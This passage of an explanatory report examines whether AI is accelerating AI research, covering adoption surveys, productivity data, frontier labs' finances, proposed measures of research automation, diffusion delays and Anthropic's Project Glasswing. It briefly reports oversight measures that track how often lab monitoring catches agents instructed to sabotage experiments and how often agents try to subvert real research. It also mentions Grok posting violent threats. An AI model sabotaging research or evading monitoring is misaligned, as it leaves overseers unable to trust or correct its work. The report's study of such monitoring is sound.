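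The explanations for Anthropic's acceleration also lead to different predictions for 2027. If Anthropic has mainly caught up with a training method that OpenAI used first, its index should keep rising at about the new rate. If AI is now driving the research and each model helps more than the last, its rise should speed up again, unless the growing difficulty of finding new ideas cancels the gains.

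## What economy-wide adoption figures can and cannot show

AI labs keep most of the evidence about how fast their research is moving private, so people arguing about AI's pace often cite public statistics on how many firms and workers use it. These statistics are useful for judging the main claim of the normal-technology thesis, which is about diffusion, but they can't show whether AI is speeding up AI research.

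### What each measure asks

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks and asks whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. In the survey covering September 21 to October 4, 2026, 24.6 percent said yes, up from 17.3 percent in November 2025, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Earlier figures aren't comparable because, until November 2025, the bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services. When it began asking about any business function, the share jumped from about 10 to about 18 percent, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026).

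The bureau changed the wording again in October 2026. Because of an executive order, it now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that 13.9 percent of businesses are now unsure whether they use AI, up from about 10 or 11 percent in late 2025. Nobody has established that the new name caused the rise.

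Adoption figures vary widely between surveys. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) compares three from late 2025. The Census survey found that 18 percent of firms used AI. A survey of individuals found that 41 percent of workers used generative AI for work, though only 12 percent used it daily. A survey of executives implied that 78 percent of the labour force worked at firms that used AI.

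Part of the gap between the Census and executive surveys comes from firm size. Suppose 99 firms have five workers each, one has 500, and only the large firm uses AI. Then 1 percent of firms use AI, but half of all workers are at a firm that does. Allen thinks such differences explain most of the gap. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, weighted the bureau's survey answers by employment and got only 32 percent. Weighting therefore seems to account for about 14 of the gap's 60 points. Allen also suggests that executives may feel pressure to report AI use, and that businesses answering the Census may count only substantial use. These explanations may matter more than he suggests.

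Payment records avoid some of these problems. The payments company Ramp found that 55.9 percent of the businesses in its sample paid for an AI product in September 2026. The sample covers only Ramp's customers, though FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes the figure as more than half of all businesses. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) adds that Ramp's index misses free tools and that a firm may pay for a subscription its staff rarely use.

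The Census Bureau also surveys households. In June 2025, more than half of adults said that someone in their household had used AI in the previous two months, and 20.9 percent reported using it as an assistant for work, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026). The bureau released these answers ten months after collecting them, a long delay for a technology that changes this quickly.

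None of these questions measures what firms gain from AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. Although 69 percent of firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. More than two thirds of the executives regularly used AI themselves, but average use was 1.5 hours a week.

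Productivity statistics measure output per hour worked, whatever the cause. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports growth of 2.4 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026. Productivity has grown 2.3 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle. The faster growth may include some benefit from AI, but the period began three years before ChatGPT's release, and the average since 1947 is 2.2 percent.

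### Why these figures miss the labs

If frontier labs employ 20,000 research staff in a US workforce of about 160 million, those staff make up 0.0125 percent of workers. If they doubled their output, national productivity would rise by 0.0125 percent, assuming each produced as much as an average worker before. If each had produced as much as 20 average workers, it would rise by about 0.25 percent.

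Neither change would stand out in the productivity statistics. The bureau's first estimate of productivity growth over the year to the third quarter, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was 0.3 percentage points lower than its revised estimate. That routine revision was more than 20 times as large as the smaller effect, and it also exceeded the larger one. The actual effect on the statistics could be even smaller, because national accounts generally value a company's in-house research at cost. A lab that made twice as many discoveries for the same money might not appear any more productive.

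Adoption surveys also don't show how much of a lab's work is automated. A lab that uses AI to fix code and a lab that agents run almost entirely would both answer yes if the Census Bureau asked whether they use AI, and every frontier lab would have answered yes long ago.

| Measure | What it counts | Latest figure | Change if labs doubled their research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census business survey | Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 24.6% (autumn 2026) | None, since labs already answer yes |
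| Worker survey | Workers who use generative AI for work | 41% (November 2025) | None, since researchers already use it |
| Ramp index | Ramp's customers that paid for AI that month | 55.9% (September 2026) | None, since it ignores what firms do with AI |
| Productivity growth | Change in output per hour over a year | 2.4% (third quarter of 2026) | About 0.01 percentage points |

Surveying hours of use would hardly help. If all 20,000 researchers increased their AI use from 10 hours a week to 40, the average across the workforce would rise by less than 14 seconds a week.

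Figures for a single industry are also too broad to show how much AI research is automated at one company. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 39.7 percent of firms in the information sector, which includes software publishers, used AI in early May, with no significant change since December. Yet the share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude led rose from less than 1 percent in February to about 26 percent in August.

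### Inferring economic effects from lab progress

Rapid change in the labs also doesn't mean that the economy is changing quickly. Suppose a new capability takes two years to develop and 18 years to spread. If a lab doubles its speed, it finishes development a year sooner, and the full effect arrives after 19 years instead of 20. This is Amdahl's law again, with diffusion as the part that doesn't speed up.

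The evidence so far fits this picture. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since late 2025, but the share of US firms using AI rose by only about seven percentage points over roughly the same period. Tabarrok reports that in a Census supplement run from November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7 percent of firms said AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three years.

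These surveys mostly describe the effects of models from 2025 or earlier. The example also assumes that a much better system would take as long to spread as a weaker one, which the AI Futures Project disputes. Faster research in the labs doesn't settle that dispute, because how quickly a system spreads depends on what users and institutions do with the results.

### How Narayanan and Kapoor use adoption data

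Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who call AI adoption unprecedentedly fast confuse deployment with diffusion. A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new model at once, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what.

Their best-known example is reasoning models. In the 2025 interview with O'Reilly, Narayanan said that about a year after the first of these models came out, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7 percent of its paying users used them on a given day. The figures came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Narayanan considered the models very useful, so he took their low use as evidence that the real bottleneck was changing habits and learning new skills.

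*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* also criticises a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. The guide argues that these were mostly curious people trying something they had heard about, and that two months is too short for anyone to reorganise their work. A year later, ChatGPT had apparently reached only 200 million users.

This evidence shows that people with access to a better model may not use it, even when it is a click away. It is much weaker evidence that diffusion takes decades. The guide says that use of reasoning models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. The product's design was therefore part of the obstacle, and OpenAI removed that part with one release. People may still take much longer to learn what to do with the models' answers.

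The ChatGPT figures also describe the general public, while the objection from automated research is about the people who build the models. OpenAI's researchers roughly quadrupled their use of AI within weeks in the summer of 2026. That increase is consistent with low use among customers and is not evidence that customers will follow.

### What the public would notice

In early 2026, Dean Ball predicted in Hyperdimensional that automated research might greatly speed up AI progress without most of the public or policymakers noticing, especially at first. Ball compares these observers to someone on a pavement who sees one Bugatti pass at 200 miles an hour and another at 300. Both cars seem extremely fast to the bystander, who can't appreciate how different the two speeds are to a driver. Ball expects pundits to conclude that automated research was another empty promise.

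Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimates that better methods let a lab get about four times as much out of the same compute each year. Ball suggests that automated researchers might raise this multiplier to 4.8 or 8. It could reach 40 if gains grew in proportion to the number of researchers, but Ball thinks this is unlikely. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft emails might not notice even a rise to 8, because the old model already drafted them well enough.

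Ball also describes an outcome that people would notice, in which automated research produces a fundamentally different kind of AI instead of faster progress with the current kind. Ball doesn't know which outcome is more likely.

The prediction is plausible, but public indifference can't confirm it, because people would also notice nothing if research weren't accelerating. Slow adoption is ambiguous too, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect it and so does anyone who believes Cotra's scenario. In that scenario, labs use their best systems mainly for research, and little changes outside the labs until late. Only evidence from inside the labs can distinguish the two views early on.

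### Measures that could detect automated research

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. Ten of them could help show how far a lab has automated its research or how fast it is progressing.

| Measure | Possible sign of automation | Who has the data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | Models do well at more than coding | Labs and outside testers | Tests are tidier than real research |
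| Trials of people, AI and mixed teams | AI alone beats mixed teams | Labs and outside researchers | Results depend on the people's skill |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | It falls faster than before | Labs, with partial outside estimates | Automation may not be the cause |
| Staff surveys | Researchers report larger gains | Labs | Answers are subjective |
| AI's role in major decisions | Staff adopt its advice largely unchanged | Labs | Staff may understate its role |
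| Researchers' use of time | More time directing and checking agents | Labs | Priorities can change for other reasons |
| Number of researchers | It falls | Labs, with outside estimates | Hiring may rise until automation is complete |
| Division of compute | More goes to the lab's own agents | Labs, with outside estimates | Customer demand also affects the split |
| Compute's share of research spending | It rises | Labs | Larger training runs also raise it |
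| Actions agents may take without approval | The list grows | Labs | Practice may differ from the rules |

The other four measures concern oversight. They include how often a lab's monitoring catches an agent that researchers have told to sabotage an experiment, and how often agents try to subvert real research.

The measures are more informative together. If a lab's own agents and its customers both use three times as much compute, the lab may just be growing. If its agents' use rises tenfold while customer use stays level, the lab is probably handing more work to agents. Researchers' time records could then show whether people had moved from doing experiments to supervising them.

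Even good adoption data could miss the most important change. A rise in the automated share of research from 95 to 100 percent would barely move the figures, but it would remove the limit that Amdahl's law sets on the total speedup. Chan and colleagues warn about this kind of jump and note that most of their measures record automation only after it has happened.

A more immediate problem is that outsiders can only roughly estimate the number of researchers, from sources such as LinkedIn, and the division of compute, from spending. Labs already have the records for precise figures, since they track compute closely and need payroll and spending data for their accounts. Chan and colleagues consider the division of compute highly sensitive, because competitors could learn from it how much compute a lab has and how productively the lab uses it. Labs have released some results voluntarily, including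 Anthropic's staff poll and OpenAI's figures on the compute its coding agents use, but each lab chose what to count and when to publish.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the most sensitive figures in confidence and perhaps publish only industry totals. These totals would hide differences between labs, which could be large if Anthropic has gained more from AI than Google DeepMind. A lab might also understate its automation to avoid government intervention. To make this harder, Chan and colleagues recommend that outside organisations check the labs' results or collect the data themselves, using the same methods at every company.

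## How labs' need for revenue ties research to the market

Labs rarely reveal how they divide their compute, but Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. It spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of that year. Most of that went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

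These accounts help test another reply to the objection from automated research. A lab can adopt its own agents without waiting for anyone, but it has to pay for the chips they run on. The money comes from customers, or from investors who expect customers. If businesses adopt AI slowly, sales grow slowly, investors eventually stop making up the difference, and the lab can't afford the compute its research needs. Slow diffusion would hold back research inside the lab as well as change outside it. If so, Cotra's scenario, in which labs sell just enough to keep going and use their best systems for research, could not last long.

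### From customers to compute

Anthropic similarly warned investors that it must "grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to pay for what it has agreed to buy (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). These commitments total $900.9 billion, mostly for compute and supporting infrastructure (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*). About $71 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and $452 billion before the end of 2030. Anthropic may have to pay some of this even if it doesn't use the capacity, while many of its customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Amodei has said the company plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning he expects sales to exceed it about nine times in ten.

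Research also brings in revenue, because customers pay for better models. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd describes a flywheel in which more revenue buys more compute. Anthropic's compute spending, for example, is growing about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch AI's Josh You. The company's quarterly revenue had grown twelvefold in a year, to $17 billion.

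But the margin narrowed over the summer. In the second quarter, Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute (Forlini 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Revenue per dollar of compute fell from about $2.07 that quarter to about $1.70 in the third, partly because Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute at short notice, which costs much more than compute under long contracts (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

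### The slowdown at OpenAI

OpenAI is still private, so most of its figures come from leaks, and they are less reliable than Anthropic's. The table compares the two.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | About $10 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Latest growth | Up 47% on the second quarter | Annualised revenue flat for two months |
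| Growth in compute spending | About 4 times a year | About 3 times a year |
| Money available | $146.6 billion in September, then about $81 billion from selling shares | $130 billion on its balance sheet |

Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic's $146.6 billion includes a credit line. The company also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) attributes $94 billion of it to an accounting adjustment, which used no cash.

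OpenAI is operating at a loss, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. At the end of November its annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was about $50 billion. That was roughly the same as two months earlier and 20 percent below the company's target, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, which is 80 percent above the forecast at the start of the year, according to *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu. OpenAI has reduced the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, and by November 6 it had raised only about $11 billion.

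The sequence fits the revenue argument well. A model disappointed customers, they didn't increase their spending, and investors became more cautious. But it is poor evidence that slow diffusion caused the trouble. Early testers disliked GPT-6.2, and OpenAI's customers could choose well-received models from Anthropic and Google instead. A lab can lose sales to a rival while the market keeps growing. There is also no sign yet that OpenAI has reduced its research, and it still expects to use up $40 billion in 2027.

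### Investors who pay in advance

Investors can fund research for years before customers pay for it. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic had raised $141 billion when it filed to sell shares and still had $131 billion of it. The public offering then raised about $81 billion more. Anthropic keeps that money even if its share price falls, and its founders hold a special class of shares that lets them largely control the company. Unhappy shareholders can therefore make it harder for Anthropic to raise more money, but they would struggle to force it to spend less on research.

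Some investors may also be funding labs because they expect AI to improve itself. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to "close the loop" of AI research and a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Investors who believe this could keep funding a lab through several years of weak sales because they expect profits later.

Socher's company, Recursive, is a clearer case, having raised $650 million when it had fewer than 30 employees and no product, according to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million* (2026). So investors will fund this research at a company with no customers, but not yet on the scale of a frontier lab. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, $650 million would pay for about six days of compute.

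The largest sums come from companies that also gain when a lab succeeds. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with compute, invest in it, buy its models and compete with it. They have a reason to support the lab through a bad year, because they would lose both a customer and an investment if it failed. But a fall in demand for AI would strain them too.

On December 4, reports of OpenAI's flat revenue helped push down the shares of other AI companies. CoreWeave, which rents out computing capacity for AI, fell 12 percent in a day, although a Senate hearing involving the chipmaker Nvidia had also worried investors. If adoption stalled across the industry, labs' usual backers would have less money to invest just when the labs needed it most.

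### A few heavy users, or a rich parent

A lab doesn't need most businesses to adopt AI if a few of them use enough of it. *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) links Anthropic's commercial success to Claude Code, its coding agent. The share of US firms using AI has risen only slowly, so new American adopters can't account for Anthropic's twelvefold growth. Anthropic puts its net revenue retention at about 900 percent, which means roughly that customers from a year earlier were spending nine times as much.

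Five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. That averages about $1.7 billion each. If some of them build Claude into their own products, their spending also depends on demand from a wider public, but the figure still shows how heavily a lab can depend on a few customers.

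Revenue from coding could support a lab for some time. If employers spent $40,000 a year on agents for each of a million programmers, that would cover Anthropic's compute bill at its third-quarter rate. This is about $170 per programmer per working day, far less than the $600 a day that OpenAI's median researcher was using by August. But if the bill kept growing fourfold a year, after two years Anthropic would need 16 million programmers at the same spending, a large share of the world's professional programmers. It would then have to charge more per programmer or find other industries that adopt AI as readily.

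Anthropic's revenue depends on diffusion, but mainly among the fastest adopters, whom the AI Futures Project expects to set the pace. A lab can keep earning revenue while hospitals take twenty years to reorganise around AI, provided that software companies keep buying.

A lab with a rich parent company depends even less on sales of AI. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising and could pay for research out of those profits for years. This is the clearest case in which research can continue without widespread adoption of AI. But a parent company has its own priorities, and Google reportedly put defending its search business ahead of coding agents.

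### Serving customers or doing research

Every lab has to divide its compute between earning money now and improving the next model. Take a lab about the size of Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, one that spends $40 billion a year on compute and earns $68 billion a year in revenue. Suppose it uses 30 percent of the compute to serve customers and the rest for research, roughly as Anthropic did in the first half of the year.

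The table shows what happens if the lab moves a tenth of its total compute, worth $4 billion a year, in either direction. Research effort is calculated using Greenblatt's weights, with labour held constant. Revenue is proportional to the compute that serves customers.

| | Before | A tenth moved to research | A tenth moved to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for customers | $12 billion | $8 billion | $16 billion |
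| Compute for research | $28 billion | $32 billion | $24 billion |
| Research effort | 1.00 | 1.06 | 0.93 |
| Annual revenue | $68 billion | $45 billion | $91 billion |

Moving compute to research is a bad deal on these numbers. The lab gives up $23 billion in sales for 6 percent more research effort, when it could have rented the same extra compute for $4 billion and kept its customers. The move makes sense only if it loses less than $4 billion in sales, about 6 percent of revenue, or if nobody has spare compute to rent. If compute at short notice costs twice the usual price, the move makes sense up to a loss of about 12 percent of revenue. The lab can limit the loss by dropping the uses that earn least, such as free accounts.

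A lab that stopped serving customers would gain only 17 percent in research effort, since most of its compute was already used for research. The gain could be as high as 43 percent if labour can't make up for scarce compute at all. A lab can therefore keep its customers without slowing its research much, which makes one version of Cotra's scenario less likely.

Moving compute from research to serving customers looks far more attractive, since it would add $23 billion in sales for a 7 percent loss of research effort if customers bought all the extra capacity at the same price. Anthropic can't count on prices holding, because lower prices and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue growth between the second and third quarters. A lab that cut back its research would also risk releasing a weaker model next time, and customers respond quickly, as OpenAI's autumn shows.

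When demand stalls, a lab gives up little revenue by using the compute it had reserved for customers for research instead. It has also committed to buy more compute, and must pay for much of it even if demand doesn't grow. A slowdown in adoption could therefore speed up research for a year or two before the shortage of money slowed it down.

### How long a lab could continue

Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate. The proceeds of the public offering and the money it had in September total about $228 billion. Its costs apart from compute are about $22 billion a year, excluding a non-cash charge for donations. The estimate assumes that adoption stalls in October 2026, that Anthropic raises no more money, and that it spreads its commitments evenly after the first year.

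| If adoption stalled | How long the money would last |
|---|---|
| Revenue stays at $68 billion a year, and Anthropic buys only the compute it has committed to | Almost 4 years |
| Revenue falls by half, with the same purchases | About 2½ years |
| Revenue stays at $68 billion, but compute spending keeps growing fourfold a year | Less than 2 years |

In the first case, Anthropic would be spending about $117 billion a year on compute once the larger commitments began. With no new customers to serve, it could give research nearly four times as much as in autumn 2026. If it could instead cancel its commitments and hold spending at the third-quarter level, sales would more than cover its costs and it could continue more or less indefinitely, but its compute would grow only as fast as chips got cheaper.

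OpenAI has less financial leeway. If all of the $130 billion on its balance sheet is cash, the money would last almost three years at the 2026 rate of spending. But OpenAI's forecast for 2027 presumably assumes growing sales. If sales stayed flat and OpenAI used up cash twice as fast, the money would last less than a year and a half.

A frontier lab could therefore keep advancing for about two to four years without any growth in adoption, and for longer if investors or a parent company kept funding it. This depends most on existing customers continuing to pay, because a lab that loses them to a rival has much less time than one whose market has stopped growing.

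Whether a few years is enough depends on how fast automated research can progress. Chan and colleagues calculated that progress could become ten times as fast within about eighteen months of full automation. A lab that automated its research soon enough could pay for that with money it already has. If acceleration takes a decade, or needs compute to keep growing fourfold a year, a lab would have to sell much more AI in the meantime to pay for it.

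## Whether real-world limits still hold when a large capability gain is released

A lab that depends on revenue has to release at least some of what its research produces. Narayanan and Kapoor expect even a very large capability gain to spread slowly after release, while the AI Futures Project expects a capable enough system to overcome most of the obstacles to its spread. Better AI shortens some parts of the delay between a capability and its effects much more than others.

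### The parts of the delay

In the slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan follows one capability from the lab to its effects. Language models made AI code editors possible, the editors let individuals create simple apps, and the last stage is software tailored to each person. The process can be divided more finely into six delays: companies must build products, users must learn them, organisations must rearrange their work, people must come to trust the results, regulators must give permission, and some physical processes take a fixed time.

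Better AI probably helps most by shortening product development. A general model can do many jobs without special software and can write much of the software it does need. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for some fields, but not for tasks that are hard to simulate and where mistakes have serious consequences. In a passage the AI Futures Project quotes, they say language models have made a translation app relatively trivial to build. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar process, but it took more than two decades because safety limited how much each new version could drive.

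Users have less to learn when a model can work out what they mean, but they still have to discover where each new model fails. Narayanan and Kapoor note in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that AI companies have begun to help customers with this. OpenAI's engineers, for example, work with the tractor maker John Deere and directly with farmers on advice about spraying pesticide. OpenAI would have little reason to provide this help if customers could manage with the model alone.

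Reorganising work takes agreement as well as intelligence. The guide points out that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see how much the lack of modernisation costs. Better equipment has existed for decades, so inventing still better equipment wouldn't remove the obstacle.

Trust comes from a record of results, and showing that a system is more reliable may take a longer record. If a system handles 3,000 cases without a failure, a hospital can be about 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000. To show that it fails less than once in 100,000, the hospital needs about 300,000 cases without a failure. At 20 cases a day, 3,000 cases take five months and 300,000 take 41 years. But a thousand hospitals that pooled their records could collect 300,000 cases in about two weeks. Trust can build quickly once many people use a system,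 because cautious adopters can use the evidence from those who were willing to try it sooner.

AI can draft an application to a regulator and help officials read it, but waiving a legal requirement is up to the officials. The AI Futures Project expects AI to influence them, and cites a survey in which 51 percent of government employees used AI at least several times a week. The survey is weak evidence that approvals will get faster, since an official who drafts memos with AI may still have to ask for the same tests.

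Physical processes are the hardest to shorten. Concrete has to set, and patients have to take a drug long enough for its effects to show. Narayanan and Kapoor extend the point to knowledge about society, which may require experiments on people or organisations. They see "hard limits to the speed of knowledge acquisition" here, because societies won't and shouldn't let AI developers expand such experiments quickly. The AI Futures Project replies that a better AI could learn more from the data it already has. ChatGPT alone has a few hundred million conversations a day, and some people are very good at social science without running experiments. This is a fair reply for questions that existing data can answer, but conversations can't show whether a new drug damages the liver after a year.

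Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the steps slowed by regulation or other outside constraints set the pace of the whole process. In the guide, they say they have repeatedly found that AI speeds up steps that weren't holding a process back, because earlier technologies had already made those steps fast. If they are right, an AI that is ten times better at the fast steps changes little.

### Rentosertib and the length of clinical trials

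Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), used AI both to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. The company's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, said in a briefing that its record for going from nothing to a drug candidate is 9 to 18 months, but "after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic" (Clinical Research News, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, 2026).

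An early trial's results, published in June 2025, were encouraging but uncertain. After 12 weeks, patients taking 60 milligrams a day could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air on average, while those taking a placebo lost 20.3. But the confidence interval for the placebo group ran from a loss of 116 millilitres to a gain of 76. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that the investigators called for longer or larger trials. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had received a dose in the Phase 3 trial, the last large test before a company applies for approval. The trial will follow 320 patients for 52 weeks, and its lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

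Each patient's 52 weeks of treatment, which better AI can't shorten, account for only one of the three to four years. Much of the rest goes on recruiting patients, analysing the results and waiting for regulators, and people could speed up all three. About 15 months also passed between the publication of the early results and the first Phase 3 dose, roughly as long as Insilico takes to find a candidate. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that the company saved time elsewhere by going to Phase 3 in China without the usual intermediate trial. Any company could try that, whether or not it uses AI.

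A better AI might also shorten trials indirectly by finding better drugs. As a rule, a drug with twice the effect needs only a quarter as many patients to show it works, so a trial of 320 could shrink to 80. But a small trial can miss dangerous side effects. Suppose half the patients take the drug and it seriously harms one person in 100. Shrinking the trial from 320 patients to 80 would lower the chance of including at least one such case from 80 percent to 33 percent. Regulators would therefore have good reason to insist on a large trial even for a very effective drug.

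AI could still make a large difference to medicine without shortening any trial. If half of new drugs succeeded in trials instead of one in ten, patients would get five times as many new treatments for the same amount of testing, though each would take as long as before to arrive.

### Careless adopters and whole jobs

The AI Futures Project begins its case with examples of people using AI without waiting until they can trust it. In July 2025, after an update by Elon Musk's company xAI, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, began calling itself "MechaHitler" and posting violent sexual threats. The company took it down briefly, and after it returned, millions of people went on asking it factual questions. The group also cites a study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year, even though lawyers have had to admit that AI invented cases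 they cited in court.

These examples show that people will use AI they have little reason to trust, at least when they can start on their own and expect little harm from mistakes. They don't show that the work has changed as quickly as people have adopted AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in competitive fields such as law, AI can lead to an arms race in which both sides produce more without much benefit to society. If each side's lawyers write twice as many pages, the court has more to read and the case may take just as long.

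The group also argues that a general, somewhat humanlike system can fill an existing role, so that a lawyer could consult it as they would a paralegal. This becomes more important as AI improves. An insurer whose AI can do only part of a clerk's job has to redesign the work around it and decide when a person takes over, but once AI can do the whole job, the insurer can send it the same claims and expect the same decisions back.

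This is the best reason to think that a large capability gain would spread faster than a small one. But factory owners gained little when they first used electricity this way, as a direct replacement for steam. An AI clerk would probably bring a larger gain, since it could cost much less than a person and work all night. The insurer would still have to decide who is responsible for its mistakes and which payments it may approve. The argument is also weaker for physical work. The AI Futures Project acknowledges more barriers in industry, especially where companies have to build robots and refit factories, though it expects AI to help overcome them.

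In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why AI can seem to spread faster than it does. People who got the internet in the 1990s often had to wait until they could afford a computer, and by then many had practised at work or at a friend's house. A company can now release a new AI feature to everyone on the same day, so everyone has to decide at once whether to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor think same-day release has made diffusion only slightly faster, because people still need time to learn.

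### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced on April 7, 2026, is a closer test of what happens after a sudden gain. It scored about 161 on Anthropic's capability index, up from about 153 for Claude Opus 4.6 two months earlier. At the previous rate of 15.7 points a year, that gain would have taken six months. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports Anthropic's estimate that progress had become 1.86 or 4.28 times as fast, depending on which model it took as the start of the change. The higher figure depends heavily on Mythos itself, and the next model, Opus 4.7, was back on the old trend.

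Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos to human research done without significant help from AI, so Mythos is poor evidence that AI had begun to improve itself. But how quickly the rest of the world can use a gain depends little on what caused it.

Anthropic (2026) described the model as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker break into a system. It didn't release the model publicly because it thought no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. Instead, it set up Project Glasswing, which initially gave access to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. By late May, Anthropic and these partners had found more than ten thousand flaws rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's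 *Project Glasswing* (2026). The Cloud Security Alliance reports that the program later expanded to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, on the blog Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier disputes that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Mozilla's results suggest that it is. While testing Mythos, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, so the increase may not be due entirely to the model.

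Some parts of the delay almost disappeared.

| Part of the delay | What happened with Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| Building products | Short: within seven weeks, Anthropic was offering security teams the tools that it and its partners had built |
| Learning to use it | Short: most partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws after a month |
| Reorganising work | Mixed: some companies released far more patches than usual, but volunteers fell behind |
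| Earning trust | Long: outside security firms had reviewed only 17 percent of the open-source findings by November |
| Meeting regulation | Little formal approval, but industry custom allows about 90 days to fix a flaw before its details become public |
| Physical processes | Almost none, although users still have to install each patch |

The work on open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, shows where the long delays were. Anthropic used Claude to search this software for vulnerabilities and sent many of the results to the maintainers, often unpaid, who look after each project. The table below compares the May figures in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, some of which Coopersmith (2026) quotes, with later figures from Anthropic (2026).

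| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week, while maintainers patched about 23. The backlog of unpatched flaws it had reported tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,458. In May, some maintainers had already asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

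### How far repairs really lagged

Critics have described the results as even worse. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 fixed flaws in early November, 15 more than in September. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German review of the dispute, explains that the 217 are the flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, whereas the company's total of 629 includes patches from maintainers who never replied to its reports. Anthropic's total was 421 in September, so by that count maintainers patched 208 flaws in two months rather than 15. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and that outsiders can't see what partners such as Microsoft fix in their own software.

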